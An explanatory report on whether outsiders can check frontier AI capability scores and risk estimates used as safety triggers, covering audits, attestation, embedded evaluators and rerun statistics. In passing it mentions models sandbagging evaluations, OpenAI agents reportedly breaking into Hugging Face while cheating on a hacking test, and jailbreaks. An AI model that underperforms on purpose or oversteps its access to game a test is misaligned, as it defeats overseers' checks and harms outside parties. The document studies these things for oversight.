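# Checking AI capability evaluations and catastrophe risk estimates from outside, and what that means for safety triggers

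## Two candidates for a safety trigger and what it means to check them

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, have promised to tighten their safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. Such a promise needs a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that, once met, creates an obligation such as stronger security, an outside audit or a halt to release. Developers and regulators can base the condition on what a model can do or on how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. Either way, somebody has to establish whether the condition holds, and it matters a great deal what outsiders can check, because the people who know most about a model work for the company that would have to meet the obligation.

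Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 54% of a set of hacking tasks, and that releasing the model adds a 0.01% chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. An outsider with access to the model and the tasks could check the first figure by running the tasks again and counting the successes, which would take some days of work and money for computing time. There is no similar test to rerun for the second figure. The outsider could ask for the calculation, dispute its assumptions, or build a competing calculation. Waiting to see whether an attack happens wouldn't settle the question within anyone's career, because the estimated risk is only one in ten thousand per year.

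### What the two figures are

The 54% is the score from a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do, such as a set of hacking tasks or biology questions. Testers run the model through a harness, meaning the software, tools and settings that connect it to the tasks. The score depends on the harness and on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A model with good hacking tools and ten tries at each task may do far better than the same model with one try and no tools, so a report of the 54% is incomplete without a description of the harness and elicitation.

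The 0.01% is a risk estimate, meaning a stated probability and severity of harm over a period. It comes from a risk model, which is a chain of assumptions and calculations. For a biological weapons attack, the chain might run from the number of people who want to carry one out, through the share of them who would use the AI model, to the casualties from a successful attack. One link is uplift, or how much the AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the same person without it. Capability evaluations often inform the uplift estimate. A doubtful evaluation score can therefore make the risk estimate doubtful, but most of the estimate would be open to question even if the score were sound.

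Each figure has a matching threshold. A risk threshold is a trigger stated as a maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. Aviation has long used them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of a workshop it held with the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a trigger stated as a capability that a model must not have without specified safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the published biosafety thresholds are mostly variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

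That wording contains no score, so someone still has to decide which tests bear on the question and what result would count as "significantly". An outsider may therefore be able to confirm the 54% and still not be able to tell whether the developer has crossed its own threshold. The safeguards that a threshold calls for are loosely defined too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-3, one of the tiers in its safety policy, without numerical thresholds or measurable performance criteria.

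### Four kinds of checking

People who ask for a "verifiable" trigger may have any of four activities in mind, and the two figures fare differently under each.

Replication means running the same test on the same model with the same materials to see whether the result is the same. Replicating a score can expose miscounting, selective reporting of favorable runs, or fabrication. Models vary from run to run, so the checker should expect a figure near 54% and needs a rule for how large a difference to accept. Replicating the risk estimate is easy, but the checker learns almost nothing from it. Anyone with the developer's spreadsheet can enter the same inputs and get 0.01% every time, which confirms only the arithmetic.

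In a reproduction, an independent team tries to reach a compatible result with its own materials and methods. A second team might write new hacking tasks of similar difficulty and build its own harness. It would not expect 54% again, and it has to say beforehand what it would count as agreement. A team reproducing the risk estimate would build its own risk model from scratch. A large gap between the two estimates would be informative, but agreement would be harder to interpret, because both teams may have consulted the same experts and relied on the same weak assumption.

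A checker can inspect the reasoning and inputs without producing a new result. To check a score, they read the tasks, the settings and the transcripts of the model's attempts. To check a risk estimate, they go through the chain and ask where each number came from. Risk estimates depend on this kind of checking more than scores do, and developers have been slow to let outsiders do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% on third-party validation of its risk models. OpenAI drew on information from outside experts when it wrote the models, but only its own staff approved them.

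The last kind of check is comparison with later events. This is easier for the score, because once many people use a model, evidence starts to accumulate about what it can do to real computer systems, and observers can compare that evidence with the test result. A forecast of a very rare disaster is harder to check this way, because ten years without a disaster are likely even if the true risk is a hundred times higher than the estimate.

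Replication still does not test validity, which is whether a number measures what it is said to measure. If solutions to many of the hacking tasks had been on the internet when the developer gathered its training data, the 54% would partly measure memory. The score could also overstate real-world ability if every task contained a planted flaw and a clear signal of success, because a real intruder has to find a way in without knowing that one exists, and avoid detection meanwhile. It could understate ability if the harness is poor or if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In each of these cases, ten honest teams could rerun the original test and all report something close to 54%. Fresh tasks would probably reveal the memorised answers, and a reader of the tasks would notice the planted flaws, but both checks could miss sandbagging.

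### Who does the checking

An auditor, a regulator and a rival laboratory would each come to the invented developer's two figures with different means and for different reasons.

| Checker | Typical access | Powers | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whatever the contract grants, which may include unreleased models and internal documents | Can withhold approval or resign; cannot compel disclosure | A reputation for rigour, and the wish for another contract |
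| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Can order disclosure, impose penalties or stop a release, where a statute provides for it | Preventing a disaster; avoiding defeat in court and charges of obstructing industry |
| Rival laboratory | Usually the released product, as any customer sees it | None, beyond publishing its findings or complaining to a regulator | Commercial gain from a competitor's embarrassment; reluctance to invite the same scrutiny |

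A rival developer probably has the best engineers for eliciting a model's capabilities but the least access to the original developer's reasoning. It can rerun a public set of tasks on a released model, but it will not normally see the risk model, and the released version may differ from the one the developer tested. A regulator with legal powers can demand the risk model but may not employ anyone who could build another. Auditors can see a great deal, but they have to negotiate the terms of their access with the company they are judging.

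A rival's motives matter less when it disputes a score than when it disputes a risk estimate. If a rival claims that the model solves 70% of the tasks and publishes its harness, a neutral party can run the harness and check the claim, even if the rival acted in bad faith. If the rival claims that the true risk is 1% a year, the neutral party has to judge the rival's assumptions against the developer's, and both sides have money at stake. This is the strongest practical reason to prefer scores, but it holds only to the extent that outsiders can get the model and the tasks.

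### The argument for using one threshold to set the other

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out the best-known position on the choice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), arguing that risk thresholds are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This limits the harm itself, whereas a limit on hacking skill matters only because of the harm that skill might lead to, and readers have to work out the connection themselves.

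They recommend that companies define risk thresholds as a principled foundation for their decisions, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely primarily on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a particular model. They also think regulators should ultimately define the risk thresholds, and they would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable.

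The middle step is difficult because a company needs a risk model to work out which capability corresponds to a tolerable risk, and the paper describes such models as too unreliable to decide individual cases. Participants in the OECD workshop raised the same problem when they discussed translating between thresholds at different levels of abstraction. However, a company can do the translation once, before it knows how its next model will perform, with a safety margin and with outsiders reading the work. An estimate made afresh for each model has to be finished shortly before a launch, by people who know which answer would delay it. Translating once reduces the temptation to skew the estimate, though an error in the original translation would carry over to every later model.

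Capability thresholds also become outdated for reasons unrelated to the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as the most common criterion in frontier AI, and as a proxy that often neglects the threat landscape and other outside factors. If a new group forms that intends to release a pathogen, the risk from an existing model rises but its score stays the same.

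Developers have largely settled on capability thresholds, the easier measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) ranks the options much as Koessler and her co-authors do, and calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise". The brief cites their paper, and the Forum represents companies that would have to follow the thresholds, so its agreement adds little independent support.

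Training compute shows why ease of checking cannot be the only consideration. It is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act uses it to pick out models for extra duties. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the AI developer Cohere, acknowledges that compute can be quantified and externally verified, but lists ways in which better data and later refinement make models more capable with no comparable increase in compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Koessler and her co-authors would keep it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

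### What companies agreed to, and what experts wanted

Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments when the British and South Korean governments announced them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They may choose whether to define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors (AGORA, archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

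The text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so. Companies agreed to share more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all". A company could therefore meet these commitments without letting any outsider check a threshold.

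Experts surveyed a few months later wanted more than that. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to take part in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a project of the OECD and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, and 166 responded in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The highest-rated statement, averaging 1.56, was that thresholds should be "verifiable by external actors". The questionnaire explained that this meant giving outsiders the information they need to verify whether a developer has exceeded a threshold. The result therefore shows strong support for disclosure, but it does not show that respondents preferred the kind of threshold that is easier to verify.

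Respondents agreed almost equally that risk thresholds are hard to set and evaluate because reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and that capability thresholds are hard to set and evaluate because existing model evaluations are limited (1.21). The two ratings do not measure which difficulty is greater, so they don't contradict the ranking by Koessler and her co-authors. They suggest that few of these experts regarded capability evaluations as a solved problem. The group had no settled view on whether a breach of a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule such as a ban on deployment. A statement opposing such rules because the estimates are unreliable averaged 0.00. Respondents agreed that a breach should prompt closer scrutiny before deployment (1.49).

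Respondents preferred verification by accredited third parties (1.28) to verification by state bodies (0.89) or self-assessment by the companies (0.79). Support fell to 0.46 when the statement also covered auditors without accreditation. Opinions varied most on this statement and four others, which concerned training compute, pausing development at a capability threshold, separate thresholds for open models, and whether companies should carry the main responsibility for safeguards. The questionnaire did not include rival laboratories as possible verifiers.

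The differences between sectors are more relevant to the three-part recommendation. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector respondents were neutral (-0.08). Private-sector respondents were also much less concerned about the limits of model evaluations (0.67 against 1.46). They may know the tests better, or they may have a stake in tests their employers already run. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only about a fifth of respondents came from the private sector, and Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative.

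## Getting the access needed to check an evaluation

Some experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, and verifying a score takes a good deal of information. To check the invented developer's 54%, an outsider needs proof that the tested model is the one in use, a version of the model without safeguards if the test calls for one, the tasks, the harness and its settings, the transcripts of the model's attempts, and enough computing time to run everything again. Most frontier developers publish a system card, a document describing a new model's tests and safeguards, but it usually supplies only part of what an outsider needs.

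| Needed for the check | Published system card | Contracted auditor | Rival laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of which model the developer tested | A product name, sometimes a version | Usually the developer's word; with deeper access, a comparison with the released product | The released product, with no evidence that the developer tested the same version |
| A version without safeguards | At most, a statement that the developer tested one | Often, if the contract provides for it | None, unless the developer agrees |
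| Tasks | The test's name, a description, perhaps a few examples | The auditor's own tasks, sometimes a sample of the developer's | Public test sets |
| Harness and settings | A summary in prose | Code and settings, if the contract provides for them | Its own harness |
| Transcripts | Selected excerpts | Its own runs, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning | Its own runs, usually without the raw reasoning |
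| Computing time | Nothing | An allowance from the developer, and a deadline | Whatever it pays for, within customers' usage limits |

### Which model, and in what state

A product name can refer to several models. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists what a developer may be running at once, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The same model also behaves differently when the developer changes its filters or tools. Suppose the invented developer tested a checkpoint in May and released a further-trained version in June. A rival testing the released version could get a different score even if neither company made a mistake.

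An auditor with access to both versions can send them the same prompts many times and compare how often each answer comes back. These comparisons, which the paper calls statistical model signatures, show whether the two models behave alike on those prompts, but they could miss a change confined to a narrow subject.

Developers sometimes give outside testers more than the final version of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, thinks outsiders need to start earlier still. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. That problem arose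 long before there was a final version to test.

Safeguards can lower a model's score because a refusal counts as a failure. A rival that runs hacking tasks on a public product therefore measures both the model's skill and its tendency to refuse. Developers can easily switch off filters outside the model, but refusals that come from training are harder to remove. To avoid them, the developer has to supply a separate version, often called helpful-only, that follows instructions without refusing.

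### Running the test again and reading the results

Outside testers often bring their own tasks. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. This can find things the company missed, but it doesn't check the company's reported result, because nobody outside the company has run its tasks in its harness.

Transcripts show whether a model solved a task itself, found the answer online or exploited a fault in the scoring. They can also show that a broken tool caused a failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got unusually good access of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. METR then needed the companies' approval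 to disclose non-public information.

A checker also needs time to read what it receives. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

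Reruns take time too. A hundred tasks with ten tries each make a thousand attempts, and a single hacking attempt can last hours. In 2025, METR complained that it had less time to test o3 than it had been given for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Because scores vary from run to run, a single hurried rerun is weak evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

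In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and his co-authors sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. An AAL-1 audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor sends inputs to several versions of one system, reads the outputs, runs its own tests, and sees a limited amount of internal material. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and will probably miss capabilities that appear only with sophisticated elicitation.

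At AAL-2 the auditor spends months removing all the safeguards, examining samples of testing logs, interviewing staff in several departments, and rerunning a sample of the company's internal evaluations. This is the lowest level at which an outsider would normally confirm the 54%. An audit at this level should catch a company that reports only its favorable results, but it would still miss a hidden training run or a careful fraud.

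AAL-3 is a multi-year engagement with full access to the models and authority to examine any part of the company. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be actively deceiving the auditor, and adds tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and hardware tests. The paper compares AAL-4 to arms-control treaty verification. In January 2026 its authors thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they hoped both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

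They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They describe these estimates as highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A company could therefore meet the recommended minimum without any outsider rerunning its tests.

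The paper also recommends that auditors examine whole companies, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. If the contract covers only the flagship product, the auditor could write an accurate, reassuring report while staff elsewhere in the company use a riskier version.

### What developers report

Readers of a system card often can't tell how deep an outside test went. The same paper, which reviewed practice up to December 2025, found that most evaluators had only the access any customer has. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many left out details of the method. Contracts were usually confidential, and neither companies nor evaluators typically published a substantive account of the threats they were testing for.

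Standard reporting formats would help with some of this. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short form for each model. The developer lists the languages and types of input tested. For each capability, the developer gives the benchmark (a standard set of test questions), score, metric and prompting method, and makes the prompts available. The form has separate entries for safety tests and for outside risk assessments, including the assessor's name and a link to the report. Earlier formats such as Model Cards have no fixed place for much of this.

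The team tried the form on existing models and found gaps. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, has no metric for six of its eleven capability results, and its safety and outside-assessment entries are empty. The card for one of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gives a safety score of 80.6 without a metric.

EvalCards suits question-and-answer tests better than hacking tests. The form has no fields for the tools a model could use, the number of attempts or the transcripts. A developer could link its evaluation code in the footnotes, but it could also fill in every field for the 54% figure without giving a rival enough information to rerun the test.

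### Secret tasks and provable scores

Developers and auditors have good reasons to withhold some information. An attacker may learn from a detailed biology test which steps are hard and how to get past them. Published tasks also end up in training data, which lets memorised answers raise a model's score. Developers guard their weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Auditors also need to protect their tasks, because a developer that sees them can prepare for them.

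Cryptography can reduce the trust this requires. The easiest tool to use is a commitment. Before the test, the developer runs the task file, the harness and the weights through a hash function, which turns each into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprints. Anyone who later receives one of the files can recompute its fingerprint and see whether the developer has changed it. However, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the developer used that file to produce the score.

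Secure hardware can show this. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The process, known as attestation, would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer loads its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with its tasks.
2. The chip records fingerprints of the weights, tasks and harness.
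3. It runs the test and signs the score and fingerprints with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprints match the files both sides agreed to use.

Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both have to trust the chip's maker and read the harness code beforehand. To show that customers are using the same model, the developer would need to run its public service on attested hardware too. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes one trial, in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. The trial covered only small systems not in commercial use.

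With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't need to trust the chip. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model, and generates a proof that those weights produced the outputs. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. But generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and a hacking score may rest on hundreds of long attempts. The proof would also cover only the model's own calculations, so the auditor would need separate evidence that the target computers behaved as recorded in the transcript.

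Both techniques protect against a false report of a test, but neither checks whether the test was valid. A developer could obtain a genuine signature for a low score after giving the model poor tools and only one attempt.

### What accredited laboratories can and cannot certify

The certification of security products such as firewalls is a lower-tech answer to the secrecy problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, an accredited laboratory tests a product and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) explains how this works and where it fails, drawing on his experience as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory.

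The vendor writes a Security Target, which sets out its claims and which parts of the product they cover. The laboratory follows the vendor's instructions to set up the product in the configuration the Security Target covers, then runs the prescribed tests and keeps evidence for every verdict. The Security Target and a summary report become public, but the detailed technical report goes only to the national body. AI auditing could copy this arrangement, with accredited auditors showing dangerous tasks and transcripts to a qualified reviewer without publishing them.

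The certificates provide limited assurance. Each covers one version of a product in one configuration, so it doesn't apply to the next software update. Evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would be hard to fit with how often companies update AI models. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high assurance levels, and one team defeated a certified PIN-entry device with a small hole and a paperclip.

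Patel describes two difficulties that AI auditors would recognise. Vendors sometimes supply a version number without evidence that it matches the software the laboratory received, and a model's product name raises the same problem. Failures are also harder to document than successes. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the record shows the connection closing but not why. Similarly, the transcript of a failed hacking attempt may not show whether the model lacked the skill or held back. Patel is one evaluator at one laboratory, and he does not say how common these problems are.

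The comparison does not extend to rehearsal. A router improves when its vendor practises the published tests and fixes whatever fails, but a model's score is harder to interpret if the model has practised the hacking tasks.

### Rivals testing each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement, each using its own safety evaluations. Anthropic's tests simulated difficult or high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. Anthropic argued, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that laboratories should exchange information about such tests because "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." The models built to reason at length generally resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's o3 did better on alignment than one of Anthropic's own models, meaning that it behaved more as its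 developer intended.

Results that favor a competitor are easier to believe, because the company had a commercial reason not to publish them. But the exercise mostly tested how models behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what they can do. Each company also used its own tests, so neither confirmed a score that the other had reported.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same, with "employee-level" access. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord committing them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

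Publication rights were the first difficulty. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

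Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) noted that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's appointment looks stronger. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

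OpenAI's program began amid a dispute over its dismissal of three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

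Apollo's access terms are the most fully described. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can limit what they see and choose which employees they speak to. It may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

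Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, looked much like contract work.

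The criticism is fair about employee-level access, but the pilots let outsiders check more than they could with a system card or a customer account. Apollo's four months and its access to unreleased models resemble AAL-2, although OpenAI's control over interviews does not fit that level, because an AAL-2 auditor has to find out how staff make decisions in practice. It is too early to judge the results. Counting from the announcements, Apollo's pilot will run until about mid-March 2027, and Transluce's six weeks will end in late December 2026 at the earliest.

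None of the four assessments is meant to confirm a capability score. Apollo will look for signs that models subvert their developers' intentions, and METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce comes closest, since it will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. That review could show whether OpenAI's alignment tests work well, but a regulator who wanted to confirm the 54% figure would have to request a different assessment.

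## Re-running an evaluation and comparing the scores

Because scores vary from run to run, an outsider who repeats a test has to decide whether a gap between two scores is ordinary variation or a sign that something is wrong. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Before anyone runs the test, both teams write down the settings: the model version, tasks, prompts, tools, limits on time and output, number of attempts, and grading rules.
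2. Each team runs the whole test several times.
3. Each team computes an interval, meaning the range of true success rates that would reasonably fit its result.
4. The teams compare their scores against a margin that they chose in advance.
5. If the gap exceeds the margin, they change one setting at a time and read transcripts until they find the cause.

The teams need to choose the margin before they see any results, because afterwards each will know which margin suits it.

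How strictly a checker should fix the settings depends on what the checker wants to know. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises outside evaluators to grade outputs identically in every comparison. It is less strict about prompts, since a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do. A checker should fix everything when testing whether the developer reported its result honestly, but when measuring how much the model can do, the checker should fix the grading and let each team get the best performance it can.

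### Two scores on either side of a trigger

The invented developer's model solved 27 of the 50 tasks in the developer's hacking test, which gives the 54%. Suppose the developer has promised stronger security once a model reaches 60%. A second team, also invented, writes 50 new tasks of similar difficulty, and the same model solves 32 of them, or 64%. The model passes the trigger on the second team's test but not on the developer's.

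Fifty tasks are too few to settle the matter. Testers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true success rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 27 out of 50 the interval runs from about 40% to 67%, and for 32 out of 50 from about 50% to 76%. Both include 60%. Even if the two sets of tasks were equally hard and the teams equally skilled, the scores would differ by at least ten points about a third of the time. The scores therefore don't show that the developer understated its score or that the model is below the trigger. Pooling the results doesn't help much, because 59 out of 100 still has an interval of about 49% to 68%.

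More tasks would shrink the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many. For a success rate *p* and a margin *m*, a tester needs about 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*² tasks. With *p* at 54% and *m* at 5 points, that is about 380 tasks, but the developer used 50. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so the tester needs more if many of them are variations on the same exercise.

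If the second team runs the developer's own 50 tasks, it can make a paired comparison, which looks only at the tasks where the two results differ. Suppose both teams' runs solved 25 tasks, the developer's run alone solved 2, and the second team's run alone solved 7. If the set-ups were equivalent, those nine tasks would divide like nine coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. With the same totals, the most one-sided result would be for the second team's run to solve all 27 tasks that the developer's run solved, plus five more. That would still happen by chance about 6% of the time, just above the customary 5% cut-off. A more practical benefit of pairing is that the checker knows which nine tasks to investigate.

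### How many attempts to make

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the British, European and Australian members of the network ran two open models on two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), with ten attempts at each task. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 39.

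In the invented case, that much inconsistency could mean that the model always solves 15 of the developer's 50 tasks, never solves 10, and has an even chance on each of the other 25, for a true average of 55%. Two single runs would then differ by five or more solved tasks about one time in five, with no change to the model or the settings. Averaging ten attempts at every task would cut the typical error from this source from 5 points to about 1.6. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Extra attempts can't make up for a shortage of tasks, though, because they only measure the model's performance on the same 50 more precisely.

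The teams also have to agree on how to combine attempts. Testers sometimes count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@10. On that measure the imaginary model solves about 40 of the 50 tasks, or 80%, well over the 60% trigger. Seah and colleagues suggest considering such measures when a single success is enough, as it often is for an attacker who can keep trying.

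Long attacks raise a different problem, because testers may be able to run only a few attempts. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and an updated version completes it in 6 of 10. Two equally capable models could produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. The attempts do show that both versions can complete the attack, which is all a regulator needs to know for some triggers.

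### When government institutes ran the same tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each institute's part in them, found no later exercises. The late-2024 pilot is the most useful for judging how much competent teams' results differ, because three institutes tested the same model on the same questions and published the discrepancies.

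The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each ran Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five points. The teams shared code and output logs and found two causes: they used different software to extract the final answer from the model's text, and they set different limits on how much the model could write (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

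The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions, and this time there was no bug to fix. The UK got 73.3 with basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore got 77.5 with basic instructions and four examples. The US asked the model to reason step by step, spent longer refining the prompt, and got 82.7. All three scores may be accurate, but they come from different amounts of elicitation. Only the US score would have crossed a trigger set at 80.

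These institutes met weekly, could each run the open model, and could read one another's code, but they still had to debug their work together before their results on school arithmetic agreed. Dhar and colleagues want developers to report how they process, score and aggregate a model's outputs, and Singapore's problem lay partly in that processing. A rival laboratory working from a system card would have had no good way to find the problem.

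The later exercises compared scores less directly. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In the hacking part of the third, the institutes agreed on a common set-up and then varied the settings. Removing one of the model's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. These results are mildly reassuring about small departures from a developer's settings, but they come from two open models that could solve very little of Cybench.

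### Changing the harness

Larger changes to the harness can matter far more than any of those settings. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

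| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 36 points. A rerun must also copy the effort setting, as the table shows. On the Standard harness, a rerun at low effort would have scored 45 points below the published figure, but on the Provider Adapter harness the effort setting hardly changed the score.

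OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its own products use. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a minimal common interface is the fairest way to compare models from different companies. Both positions are reasonable, but a safety trigger concerns what people could get the model to do, so the stronger harness is the relevant one.

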